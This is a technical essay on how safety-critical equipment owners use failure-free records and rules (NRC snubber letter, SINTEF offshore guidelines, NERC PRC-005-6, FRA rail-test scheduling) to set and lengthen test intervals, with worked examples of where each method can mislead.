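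Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for an assessor who can divide the possible failure probabilities into several ranges and say how likely each range is. The solution also covers records with some failures, and its answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the ranges become narrower. They warn that the method is conservative only about the claim being assessed. The prior that gives the worst answer about future demands may not give the worst answer about the failure probability itself.

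Once a record contains failures, their type matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that should intervene when a self-driving car is about to do something unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log counts failures but doesn't give their type, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data cautiously. A valve log that counts unnecessary closures and failures to close together could create the same problem.

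Critics mainly object that P comes largely from expert judgement about design and checking, and experts have been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues themselves mention that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of safety assessments that failed.

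Some engineers reject any such number. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that practitioners they respect consider assigning probabilities to design faults a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that excludes predictions of software reliability from development data because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". The quotation is about a different method, but an assessor choosing P relies partly on the same kind of data.

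Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one way of approving a system to another must expect it to lead to fewer accidents, which is already a judgement about probability. They also see it as an advantage if the calculation shows little ground for confidence. This is a good answer to people who would approve a system without numbers, but it does not make P more accurate. An owner who wants to extend an interval far beyond the record is relying almost entirely on P.

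### Wear that begins after the record ends

All these calculations give every hour of use equal weight as evidence, no matter when it occurs. But if a part wears out, its record just after an overhaul is little evidence of how reliable it will be long afterward.

Suppose an owner has 200 identical actuators and inspects each one after every 5,000 hours of use. At each inspection, a mechanic replaces the seals and grease, which makes the actuator as good as new. After ten rounds, the fleet has run for 10 million hours without a failure. The 3/H bound is 0.3 failures per million hours. If the owner doubles the interval to 10,000 hours, the basic formula gives a PFD of at most 0.15 percent.

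Now suppose the grease breaks down with use, and every actuator seizes between 8,000 and 10,000 hours after its last overhaul, at 9,000 on average. None has ever run for more than 5,000 hours between overhauls, so the record shows no failures. With the new interval, all 200 actuators will seize before their next inspection. Each will be out of action for an average of 1,000 hours out of 10,000, which makes the PFD 10 percent, or 67 times the supposed upper bound. If the actuators were needed just before the inspection, almost all of them would be seized.

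More records of the same kind would not help, because a clean record up to 5,000 hours is equally likely whether or not the grease breaks down at 9,000. An owner who initially put the chance of such wear at 5 percent should still put it at 5 percent after 10 million or 10 billion clean hours.

Lengthening the interval in steps might not reveal the problem either. If the owner first moved to 7,500 hours, every inspection would still be clean, and the next step to 10,000 would seem better supported than the first. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000 after the airline had lengthened the maintenance intervals for a tail-control part, which investigators found severely worn.

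Running a few actuators to 10,000 hours on a test rig would reveal the wear, and measuring the grease at each inspection before replacing it might too. If the grease had used up 56 percent of its life by 5,000 hours and was deteriorating steadily, the owner could predict trouble at about 9,000 hours. A record of only passes and failures doesn't show how far the grease has deteriorated.

Statistical checks for ageing often need failures. In *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, Vatn recommends, in an earlier version of his procedure, plotting the cumulative number of failures over time, so that a steepening curve shows deterioration. For the actuators, this plot would be flat until the first one seized. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes during a mission takes even more testing than a constant one, because engineers have to test the system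 at each point in the mission that matters to them.

### Components with a shared cause of failure

Pooling the hours of 25 valves assumes that each valve provides separate evidence. This is reasonable for a seal that fails by chance in one valve. But all 25 may use the same hydraulic fluid, and contaminated fluid could disable all of them at once. For that kind of failure, ten years with 25 valves is ten years of evidence, not 250. The upper bound on how often it happens is therefore 0.3 per year, or 34 per million hours. Pooling the hours would give a bound of 1.4 per million hours, which is 25 times too low.

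A single bad component can also go unnoticed in pooled data. In a pool of 25 valves, 24 good ones contribute most of the hours, so the average failure rate looks low even if the remaining valve has ten times their failure rate and has passed its own tests by luck.

Butler and Finelli show how much a calculation can depend on assuming independence. In their example, separate teams write three versions of a control program, and a vote decides the output. Each version fails about once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together at some point in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To find the actual chance, the engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which would take as long as testing the whole system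 for the very low failure rate they wanted to show.

Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team.

The results of successive tests on a single system can also be correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor has some doubt that tests are independent, a longer clean record may eventually reduce confidence. A very long run of passes could come from a reliable system or from a poor one whose successes come in long runs. In their model, confidence can grow again after a few failures followed by many successes, because the failures are evidence against such long runs.

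### Changed conditions

A record without failures applies to the conditions in which the component operated. Bishop and colleagues give the example of using summer operation to predict safety in winter. For industrial equipment, Vatn recommends checking whether the load has changed for each known cause of failure and whether new causes could have appeared. His procedure multiplies the failure rate for each cause by a factor between 0.1, if the owner has eliminated the cause, and 5, if conditions are much worse. If all the actuators in the example above moved to a site with a factor of 5, their 10 million hours without failure would support a bound of 1.5 failures per million hours instead of 0.3.

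The test interval is one of the conditions under which a test record is collected. A valve tested monthly may stay free because the test moves it, but it might stick if it stood still for a year. Its monthly test record would then be a poor guide to its performance on a yearly schedule.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to a record collected under conditions that have since changed. They consider a self-driving car that has operated in winter, when 14 percent of situations are difficult, and is about to operate in summer, when 9 percent are. The assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. For each season, the assessor is also 80 percent sure that the chance of failure per situation is at most one in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that the chance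 in summer is below one in 1,000.

In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. If the car has already handled 200 summer situations, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84 to 90 percent. More winter driving beyond that adds very little, because the remaining doubt is whether winter is a good guide to summer. This ratio depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, so another owner could not simply copy it. The car also stays the same in this calculation, and the method does not yet cover a software update that coincides with a change of season.

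A simpler approach is to give old data less weight. Before each update, Vatn multiplies both gamma parameters by 0.9, partly because data from early life may no longer apply to worn components. With a clean record, however, this can have the opposite of the intended effect, because it also reduces the weight of the failure in the prior, which was the only evidence that the component can fail. Suppose the prior has the weight of one failure in 500,000 hours, and each period adds 50,000 hours without a failure. After ten periods, the ordinary update gives 1.0 failure per million hours, while the update with reduced weights gives 0.7.

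### Tests that miss defects

A clean inspection is weaker evidence if the inspector might have missed a defect. Let p be the detection probability. A part with a defect passes one inspection with probability 1 − p, and a sound part always passes if there are no false alarms. By Bayes' theorem, each clean inspection therefore multiplies the odds that a defect is present by 1 − p. If the misses are independent, n clean inspections multiply the odds by

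(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a part has a 10 percent chance of containing a crack, so the odds are 1 to 9, and p is 70 percent. Three clean inspections multiply the odds by 0.027 and reduce the chance of a crack to 0.3 percent. After ten clean inspections, the chance is less than one in a million.

But inspectors may miss the same crack every time, for example because it lies under a bracket. Suppose one crack in five is hidden like this and inspectors find the others 87.5 percent of the time. The average detection probability is still 70 percent. Three clean inspections then multiply the odds of a crack by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 0.2, which leaves a 2.2 percent chance of a crack. Ten clean inspections also leave a 2.2 percent chance, because after the first few the only cracks left are the hidden ones.

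Whenever some defects are harder to find than others, the formula with the average p makes repeated inspections look better than they are. Experiments in which inspectors examine parts with known defects can measure p, but the owner also needs to know whether different inspectors miss the same defects. Even a perfect inspection is only evidence about defects present on that day, and the part may have developed a crack since.

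The 3/H bound has the same problem, because it applies only to failures that the proof test can reveal. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find that no patient suffered a side effect to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for one, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. In software, faster computers can now run far more simulated tests than in the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the main doubt may then be whether the test equipment and the means of judging each result can be trusted.

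A record that is much better than expected can be a reason to doubt the test. If 25 valves each have a failure rate of 2 per million hours, they should have about four failures in total over ten years, and the chance of none is 1.25 percent. Suppose the owner initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that the test could not detect any failure, perhaps because a technician wired the indicator wrongly. Such a test would always produce a clean record. If the only other possibility were a working test and valves that fail at the expected rate, ten clean years would raise the 1 percent to about 45 percent. The valves may also be better than the database suggested. The owner can check the test by deliberately disabling a valve while the plant is shut down and seeing whether the test detects it.

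## Rules that change the interval after each inspection

Maintenance crews usually set the next interval with a rule based on the number of failures found, instead of calculating a new statistical bound after every inspection. Whoever wrote the rule did the statistics in advance. Such rules exist for earthquake restraints in nuclear plants, safety systems on oil platforms and the relays that protect the electricity grid. They differ in how many components they pool, how much of the inspection record they use, and how quickly they shorten an interval that proves too long.

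### Earthquake restraints in nuclear plants

A snubber is a strut that holds a pipe or a pump in place during an earthquake. It lets the equipment move slowly as it heats and cools, but resists sudden movement. A snubber that has lost this resistance may therefore cause no trouble for years. Plants inspect snubbers visually for leaks, corrosion, loose fasteners and missing parts. They also remove a sample of snubbers and test them on a special stand.

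In *Development of Alternate Visual Examination Requirements for Dynamic Restraints (Snubbers)*, Reich, Breidenbach and Grossman describe the visual inspection schedule that the industry had followed since 1975. If inspectors found no inoperable snubbers, the next inspection came after 18 months. One failure reduced this to 12 months, two to 6 months, three or four to 124 days, and five to seven to 62 days. After eight or more failures, the plant had to inspect again within about 31 days. The aim was 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the snubbers would work.

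The schedule set the next interval by the number of failures, regardless of how many snubbers the plant had. A plant that found two failures among 20 snubbers, or 10 percent, could wait six months, while one that found eight among 1,000, or 0.8 percent, had to inspect every month. Some plants had well over 1,000. Many snubbers were in places that workers could not safely enter while the reactor was running, so a short interval could mean extra shutdowns and radiation exposure. Plants often asked for waivers, which took up the regulator's time. Reich and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory nonetheless thought the strict schedule had been useful because it gave plants a strong reason to improve their snubbers.

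The regulator offered a replacement in Generic Letter 90-09, NRC's *Alternative Requirements for Snubber Visual Inspection Intervals and Corrective Actions* (1990). It works as follows:

1. Before the inspection, the plant decides whether to treat accessible and inaccessible snubbers as one group or two, and records the decision.
2. Inspectors count the rejects, N. A table gives three limits, A, B and C, for a group of that size.
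3. If N is no more than A, the next interval may be up to twice the last one, but no longer than 48 months.
4. If N is more than A but no more than B, the interval stays the same.
5. If N is C or more, the next interval is two-thirds of the last one.
6. If N lies between B and C, the cut is proportionally smaller. The new interval is T × [1 − (1/3) × (N − B)/(C − B)], where T is the last interval.

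For a group of 500 snubbers, limits A, B and C are 12, 24 and 48 rejects. If the last interval was 18 months and the plant finds 10 rejects, it may wait 36 months. With 36 rejects, halfway between B and C, the interval is cut by one-sixth to 15 months. With 48 rejects, it is cut to 12 months. (One sentence in the letter has the phrase "by as much as two-thirds", but the rule reduces the interval to two-thirds.) Under the 1975 schedule, 10 rejects of one type would have meant another inspection in 31 days.

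Reich and colleagues had calculated how many rejects a plant could find and still have 95 percent confidence that fewer than 10 percent of the group would fail during the next interval. They assumed that snubbers fail independently and at a constant rate. NRC's final limits were somewhat stricter. A group of 1,000 could keep its interval with up to 71 rejects under their Brookhaven plan, but only 56 under the final table. In large groups, A is about half of B, which makes the rule fairly stable. If 500 snubbers produce 12 rejects in 18 months and the failure rate stays constant, they should produce about 24 in 36 months, and the interval will then stay at 36 months.

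The plant must fix the grouping in advance, so it cannot separate the good snubbers from the bad ones after seeing the results. If several hydraulic snubbers share a fluid reservoir that is out of order, they all count as rejects, not as a single failure. A plant may reclassify a reject as acceptable only if it has found and corrected the cause and the snubber passes a functional test in its as-found condition.

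The rule is much weaker for small groups. For a single snubber, A and B are both zero, so one clean inspection is enough to double the interval from 18 to 36 months, and a second raises it to the 48-month cap. But a snubber with a 95 percent chance of failing within 18 months would pass one inspection in 20. If failures build up at a constant rate, a plant needs a clean inspection of about 57 snubbers to have 95 percent confidence that 90 percent would still be working at the end of a doubled interval, but the table also allows doubling after a clean inspection of any smaller group.

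The rule also lengthens intervals faster than it shortens them. Suppose a plant doubles its interval from 18 to 36 months and its snubbers then begin to deteriorate. After 36 months, inspectors find more than 48 rejects out of 500, and the next interval is 24 months. If that inspection also finds more than 48, the interval falls to 16 months. Unless the plant chooses to inspect earlier, it therefore takes five years and two bad inspections to bring the interval back below 18 months. The cut is also the same size however far the count exceeds C. If half of the 500 snubbers failed in 18 months, the rule would still allow 12 months until the next inspection, by which time 37 percent would have failed again at the same rate. The plant's safety would then depend on the letter's other requirements, which oblige the plant to justify continued operation with an unacceptable snubber or declare the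 snubber inoperable.

A more basic weakness is that the inspection can miss failures. In industry records, about 0.3 percent of hydraulic snubbers failed a visual examination, while almost no mechanical ones did. But Reich and colleagues concluded that visual examination is generally not effective at finding failed mechanical snubbers. At one plant, workers moved 624 snubbers by hand through their full range of travel and found seven failures in one year and four in another. A group of mechanical snubbers could therefore qualify for a 48-month interval mainly because the inspection has low test coverage, so most of the evidence for these snubbers has to come from tests on the stand.

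### Safety systems on oil and gas platforms

A small group can't earn a longer interval so easily under the rule that the Norwegian research institute SINTEF published for the offshore industry. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, start from the dangerous undetected failure rate that the designers assumed when they set the original test interval. They ask whether experience differs from it clearly enough to justify a change:

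1. Pool comparable components, and count their dangerous undetected failures, x, and their total hours in operation, H.
2. Estimate the failure rate as x/H and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval around it.
3. If the estimate is less than half the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies below the design rate, the owner may double the test interval.
4. If the estimate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies above it, the owner must halve the test interval.
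5. In all other cases, the test interval stays the same.

One example is a group of 800 smoke detectors with a design rate of 0.8 failures per million hours. At that rate, the owner should expect about 11 failures in two years, but finds two. The estimated failure rate is 0.14 per million hours, with a confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45, so the owner may double the test interval.

The result is seldom this clear for smaller groups. Another example has 35 blowdown valves, which release gas from the plant in an emergency. They have run for three years, or about 920,000 hours in total, with one failure. The estimated failure rate is 1.1 per million hours, less than half the design rate of 2.9. But the confidence interval runs from 0.056 to 5.2, so the true rate could also be higher than the design rate, and the test interval stays at 12 months.

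If none of the valves had failed, the owner could double the interval to 24 months, but only because Hauge and Lundteigen use a 90 percent upper confidence limit for records with no failures, instead of the 95 percent limit they use when there are failures. For these valves, the 90 percent limit is 2.5 per million hours, just below the design rate. The 95 percent limit would be 3.3, and the test interval would stay the same. Valves that fail at exactly the design rate have about a 7 percent chance of getting through the three years without a failure, which would qualify them for an unwarranted extension.

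Hauge and Lundteigen call their approach conservative because it requires a lot of evidence before any change to the test interval. That is cautious when lengthening the interval, but not when shortening it. At the design failure rate, the 35 valves should have between two and three failures in three years. Six failures would put the estimated rate at more than twice the design rate, but the confidence interval would still just include the design rate, so the rule would not require a shorter test interval until the seventh failure. If the true failure rate were twice the design rate, the chance of seven or more failures in three years would be only 29 percent.

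The rule uses the whole record, except for an initial period when faults from manufacture and installation appear, and restarts it only for equipment that has been redesigned or replaced. This makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond. Suppose that the 35 valves run for ten years without a failure, so the owner doubles their interval, and that their failure rate then jumps to three times the design rate. About two years after the jump, the estimate would exceed half the design rate and the owner would have to return to the original interval. The rule halves the interval only if the estimate exceeds twice the design rate, which would take about 20 years from the jump. Vatn's method of giving old data less weight would shorten this delay.

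The same guideline offers a more flexible version, which combines the new record with the design rate in the way that Vatn's gamma distribution does. The owner multiplies the test interval by the design rate divided by the updated rate, then rounds the result towards the original interval, using a fixed list of intervals from 1 to 36 months. The new interval must be between half and double the original, and a full halving or doubling also has to pass the confidence test. For the blowdown valves with one failure, the updated rate is 1.6 per million hours and the calculated interval is 22 months, which rounds down to 18. That is 50 percent longer than the original interval, whereas the simple rule allows no change on the same record. The flexible version is less cautious because an increase of this size needs no confidence test.

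In either version, the calculation is only part of the decision. Hauge and Lundteigen tell the owner to check whether the test reveals all dangerous failures, whether staff have classified past failures correctly, and whether the record comes from the equipment now installed. They also ask whether a component could reach its wear-out period before the next test, or whether deposits could build up in a valve that stands still for longer. If several failures share a cause, such as a repeated calibration error, they recommend finding and removing the cause instead of testing more often. These checks, unlike the calculation, could have stopped the owner of the 200 actuators whose grease broke down after 8,000 hours.

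SINTEF updated the guideline in 2021 and again in 2023. The 2023 edition, *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, still covers methods for updating failure rates and choosing test intervals, and came out of a project on automating this work. The research behind it had already departed from the 2008 rule. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), a paper from SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses Bayesian estimates and divides the record into periods. It also lets the owner compare either the failure rate with the design rate, as before, or the PFD with the highest PFD that the safety requirements allow for that group of components.

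The choice can change whether the owner can lengthen the interval. At their design failure rate, the 35 blowdown valves have a PFD of about 1.3 percent with a yearly test. If the requirements allowed 3 percent, the owner could double the interval even if the valves were no better than the designers expected. If the requirements allowed only 1.3 percent, the owner could not lengthen the interval when the valves' record matched the design rate.

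### Relays that protect the electricity grid

The rule for North American grid protection goes further and lets an owner leave most components untested in any one year. Attachment A of NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* sets out the performance-based method:

1. The owner forms a group, or segment, of at least 60 components of the same model or design standard that should perform alike.
2. The owner tests them at the standard's fixed intervals until there are results for at least 30.
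3. The owner then chooses an interval at which no more than 4 percent of the components have a "countable event", such as a failure that needs repair. The percentage covers the components tested in the past year or the last 30 tested, whichever is more.
4. Every year, the owner tests at least 5 percent of the segment or three components, whichever is more, and repeats the analysis.
5. If the share reaches 4 percent or more, the owner needs a plan to bring it below 4 percent within three years.

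Small owners can pool their components if they run a joint programme with the same procedures, according to the standard's companion FAQ. NERC does not accept manufacturers' test data or industry surveys in place of results from service. It also requires similar surroundings, so 30 relays in a clean room and 30 in a dirty one cannot be combined into a segment. NERC excludes batteries because it considers their ageing too variable to judge one battery by another.

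Thirty results are weak evidence that the share of components with a failure is below 4 percent. If all 30 components pass, the 95 percent upper bound on that share is 9.5 percent, since 0.905^30 is about 0.05. One failure among 30 (3.3 percent) also satisfies the rule, but it raises the upper bound to about 15 percent. An owner would need 74 results with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 4 percent.

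NERC derives its minimum numbers from the formula

n = p(1 − p)(z/B)²,

where p is the expected share of failures, B is the acceptable error in the estimate, and z depends on the confidence level. With p at 4 percent, B at 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, n is 59, which NERC rounds up to 60 for the size of the segment. With 85 percent confidence, n is about 32, and NERC settles on 30 as the smallest number of results. It accepts the lower confidence because the owner repeats the analysis every year. The acceptable error is larger than the share being estimated, however. The formula also relies on a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor approximation when the expected number of failures is about one.

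The rule can easily give the wrong answer for a segment with few results. If the true share of failures is 8 percent, twice the limit, the chance of finding no more than one among 30 components is about 30 percent. If the true share is 2 percent, the chance of finding two or more, which requires action, is 12 percent. With 200 results, both chances fall to about 2 percent. The rule is therefore reasonable for a company that tests hundreds of identical relays every year, but much less so for one that only just qualifies.

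The yearly minimum has a similar effect. Testing 5 percent a year means that no component goes untested for more than about 20 years. In a segment of 1,000, this gives 50 new results a year, and if a tenth of the components had failed, the owner would almost certainly find at least one of them within the year. In a segment of 60, the minimum is three components a year. With the same share failed, the chance of finding a failure in that year would be only 27 percent, and the 30 results that the rule uses would take ten years to collect.

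NERC gives a worked example with 1,000 lockout relays, which keep a circuit breaker open after a fault:

| Year | Test interval | Relays tested | Failures found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 10 years | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 8 years | 125 | 6 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 7 years | 143 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 6 years | 167 | 6 | 3.6% |

The owner tries a ten-year interval, finds too many failures, and gradually shortens the interval to six years. If six relays fail every year, the owner will eventually find six a year at any interval, because each failed relay stays undetected until its next test. The share of relays found failed at each test is the yearly failure rate of 0.6 percent multiplied by the interval, so it reaches the 4 percent limit at 6.7 years. If every countable event were a hidden failure, that limit would correspond to a PFD of about 2 percent.

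But the example makes the feedback look faster than it would be. In the first year after the change to a ten-year interval, the relays due for testing have waited only about five years since their last test, so about 3 percent of them will have failed, as before. If the owner always tests the relays that have waited longest, the expected share of failed relays will not pass 4 percent until the fourth year and will not reach 6 percent until the tenth. An owner who looked only at the first two or three years might conclude that ten years was a safe interval, and perhaps extend it again. After the share passes the limit, the owner still has three years to correct it. NERC says it keeps the number of failures constant only for the sake of the example, but the delay would occur in any real segment.

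The rule does not limit how much the interval can change in a single step. NERC's FAQ mentions that an owner might go directly from six years to 20. It suggests lengthening an interval only when the share is below 2 percent, but the rule does not require this.

The definition of a countable event also leaves out some ways protection can fail. Countable events include a component that needs repair or replacement, any condition found during maintenance that needs correction, and any misoperation caused by faulty hardware or calibration. Protection misoperates if it acts when it should not or does not act when it should. Misoperations caused by software errors, wrong settings or design errors do not count. The FAQ also excludes human errors during installation or maintenance and malfunctions that a firmware upgrade can correct. In one example, a company has 1,000 relays of one type with no hardware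 failures, but human errors have caused 100 unwanted trips. NERC considers these relays suitable for a longer interval.

This makes sense because the rule is meant to measure how fast hardware deteriorates, and testing a relay more often does not improve its software. A wrong setting that a technician finds during a test may still count, because it needs correction. But a segment can have a perfect record under the rule and still protect the grid badly. Settings are a large enough concern that NERC's protection working group chose them, together with relay failures, as the focus of its first annual report on misoperations. The report is due by the end of 2026 (Ndusorouwa, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*).

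PRC-005-6, which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved in December 2015, is still in force. NERC's *Project 2019-04 Modifications to PRC-005-6* explains that a draft of the next version would clarify which control systems the standard covers and add newer kinds of battery supply. The draft won only 35 percent approval in a ballot that closed in July 2023, and Ndusorouwa reported no further progress three years later. A draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) would require the proposal to start again under a new procedure that NERC expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027.

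### Caps, samples and the way back

The rules differ most in what they require once an interval has become longer:

| | Snubbers | Offshore safety systems (2008) | Grid protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | Share of rejects, by group size | Failure rate assumed in design | 4% with countable events |
| Largest single increase | Double | Double the original interval | No limit |
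| Longest interval | 48 months | 36 months in the flexible version | About 20 years |
| Smallest group | 1 | None stated | 60 |
| Minimum sample | Whole group at each inspection | Whole group at each test | 5% or 3 components a year |
| Record used | Last inspection | Whole record | Last year or last 30 results |
| Way back | Cut of up to one-third per inspection | Return to the original interval, or half of it | Below 4% within three years |

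The interval a rule allows depends as much on the standard of comparison as on the statistics. Suppose 500 components are tested after a year and 10 of them, or 2 percent, are found to have failed. The snubber rule would allow a two-year interval, and so would NERC's, because 4 percent would be expected to fail within two years. SINTEF's simple rule compares the estimated failure rate, here 2.3 per million hours, with the rate the designers assumed. The owner could double the interval if they had assumed 5 per million hours, but not if they had assumed 2.9. With a two-year interval, the PFD would be about 2 percent, which may be acceptable for one relay among several that protect a line, but not for a single valve that has to achieve 1 percent.

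A fixed cap on the interval protects against problems that this kind of record cannot reveal, such as wear that begins only after the longest interval used so far. Hauge and Lundteigen chose 36 months because it is the longest time between major shutdowns on the Norwegian shelf, and they thought owners should check all safety-critical equipment at least that often. NERC's 20-year limit is a by-product of the 5 percent sample and has no connection with how relays age.

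Testing a sample each year has its own advantage, however, because spreading the tests over time can reveal the first failures before the whole group fails. Suppose each of 1,000 devices fails nine years after its last test, and the owner has been testing 200 of them a year. The owner then moves from a five-year to a 20-year interval and tests 50 a year, starting with those that have waited longest. The first failures will appear in the sixth year, when about 150 devices have failed, and the owner can then test the rest early. If the owner had instead tested all 1,000 on the same day and waited 20 years, all of them would have failed before anybody found out.

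The source of the failure count also matters, because a component can pass a test and still have a failure that the test cannot detect. The snubber rule counts only failures that inspectors find, while SINTEF and NERC also count certain failures in service. The American rule for testing rails bases its intervals mainly on failures in service.

Factory acceptance sampling has for decades used more cautious rules for switching between levels of inspection. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, a customer inspects a sample from each batch of goods and accepts or rejects the batch. If the customer rejects two batches out of any five or fewer in a row, it moves to tightened inspection, and it returns to normal after accepting five in a row. Reduced inspection requires steady production and a run of at least ten good batches, and it ends with a single rejected batch. Lighter inspection therefore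 takes longer to earn than to lose, which is the reverse of the snubber rule. But a factory gets results every few days, while a plant that inspects its snubbers every 18 months would need 15 years to collect ten results.

Laboratories that calibrate measuring instruments have the opposite problem of responding too readily. Some lengthen an instrument's interval after each pass and shorten it after each failure. RP-1, the guide to calibration intervals from the association NCSL International, criticises such rules because a single result depends largely on chance, and because the interval keeps changing even after it has reached the right value. Suppose a rule adds 10 percent after a pass and halves the interval after a failure. If an instrument with a suitable interval of 12 months fails once by bad luck, its interval drops to six months. It then needs seven passes, which take nearly five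 years, to get back to about 12 months. The snubber rule has the same weakness when a group contains only one snubber, but in that case the larger step lengthens the interval.

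## Self-adaptive scheduling of rail tests

The owner of a shutdown valve seldom finds out that a test has missed a failure, because emergencies are rare. A railroad usually finds out sooner, because passing trains enlarge a missed crack until a track worker notices it or the rail breaks. In the late 1980s the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sponsored a schedule that uses both the defects that tests find and the ones they miss to set the next interval. Orringer designed it to work like a control system (*Control of Rail Integrity By Self-Adaptive Scheduling of Rail Tests*, 1990). After each test, the railroad compares the number of missed defects with a target, and tests sooner if the number is above the target.

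Most defects in modern American rail are fatigue cracks, which form and grow as wheels pass over the rail. Orringer therefore measures the test interval in millions of gross tons (MGT) of traffic instead of months. Federal rules at the time required a yearly test on the faster classes of track, whether a line carried 5 MGT a year or 50.

A service defect is one found other than by a scheduled test, including a broken rail. Orringer's target is no more than 0.1 service defects per mile of track between one test and the next. Orringer based this figure on the performance of American railroads at the time. Their tests detected between 0.4 and 0.8 defects per mile, typically 80 to 90 percent of all the defects discovered. That left between 0.04 and 0.2 per mile to appear in service, and Orringer chose a value near the middle. About one service defect in a hundred caused a derailment, so the target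 implies one derailment per thousand miles of track in each test interval. Orringer took the national average as the level of risk that society had accepted, and did not calculate whether the target was safe enough.

The schedule also needs an estimate of the warning period. Experiments and calculations suggested that a typical crack takes about 50 MGT to grow from 10 percent of the rail head's cross-section to 80 percent, at which point the rail may break under the next train. Orringer reduced this estimate to 40 MGT to allow for harsher conditions on working lines, and made that the schedule's longest interval.

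### From defect counts to the next interval

Let S be the number of service defects per mile since the previous test, D the number per mile that the latest test detected, and T the test interval in MGT. Orringer combined models of how cracks form, how fast they grow and how likely a test is to detect a crack of a given size. A straight line approximates the result:

S/D = 0.014 × (T − 10).

With tests every 20 MGT, about 12 percent of defects should appear in service, and with tests every 40 MGT about 30 percent. Setting S to 0.1 gives the interval that should just meet the target. If R is the total, S + D, this interval is

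T = 10 + 7.14/(R − 0.1),

up to the maximum of 40 MGT. Orringer plots this relation as a "master curve". On track with many defects, the railroad can afford to miss only a small share of them, so the interval has to be short. A total of 0.34 defects per mile or fewer allows 40 MGT, while a total of one per mile allows only 18.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the two defect counts by the miles of track to get S and D.
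2. Find the interval that the master curve gives for S + D.
3. If S is above 0.1, calculate a corrected interval, which is the last interval minus (S − 0.1)/0.014. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Take the average of the intervals from steps 2 and 3. If S is not above 0.1, use the interval from step 2 alone.
5. Round to the nearest 2 MGT. If the result is less than 3/4 of the last interval or more than 3/2 of it, use that limit instead.

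Orringer first tried the corrected interval alone, but it over-corrected in most cases. The averaging in step 4 and the limits in step 5 dampen the response.

In Orringer's main example, a railroad tests 35 miles of track after 34 MGT of traffic. The test detects 14 defects, and five others have appeared in service since the previous test. S is therefore 0.14 per mile, D is 0.40 and the total is 0.54. The master curve gives an interval of 26 MGT and the correction gives 31. Their average is a little over 28, so the next test comes after 28 MGT. If defects continue to form at the same rate, the model predicts 0.09 service defects per mile by then, or about three on the whole line.

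The limits can also restrict a needed change. Another line in the report had 15 service defects on 30 miles in only 12 MGT, five times the target. The calculation gives an interval of 8 MGT, but the limit raises it to 9. The limits also allow an interval to grow faster than it shrinks. An interval can go from 20 to 40 MGT in two tests but takes three to return to 20.

Orringer's last example shows a more serious weakness. A 60-mile line carries 50 MGT a year and is tested twice a year. In one year the tests detected 20 defects and 19 appeared in service, so the tests found only about half of the defects, while the model predicts more than four-fifths. S is 0.16, well above the target, yet the procedure lengthens the interval from 25 to 30 MGT. The total is low enough for the master curve to give its maximum of 40 MGT, and the procedure averages this with the 21 MGT given by the correction.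 If service defects kept appearing at the same rate per ton of traffic, there would be 0.19 per mile in the next interval, nearly twice the target.

The correction is too weak here because it leaves out D. In the straight-line formula, shortening the interval by 1 MGT reduces S by 0.014 × D, so dividing by 0.014 alone is right only where the tests detect one defect per mile, and most track has fewer. Including D would make the corrected interval for this line zero and the average 20 MGT, so the railroad would test more often instead of less.

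### Service defects as a check on the tests

Suppose a railroad uses the master curve without the correction, and its test equipment gets worse. Some defects that the tests would have detected now appear in service instead. The total hardly changes, so the curve gives much the same interval as before. Orringer represents the worse equipment by S/D = 0.015 × (T − 5), which leads to these results:

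| Total defects per mile | Interval from the master curve | Service defects per mile, normal equipment | Service defects per mile, worse equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 26 MGT | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 18 MGT | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 14 MGT | 0.10 | 0.23 |

With the worse equipment, more defects are missed as the rail ages and produces more of them. The master curve never gives an interval below 10 MGT, because in the model normal equipment misses almost no defects at that interval. The worse equipment would still miss about 7 percent.

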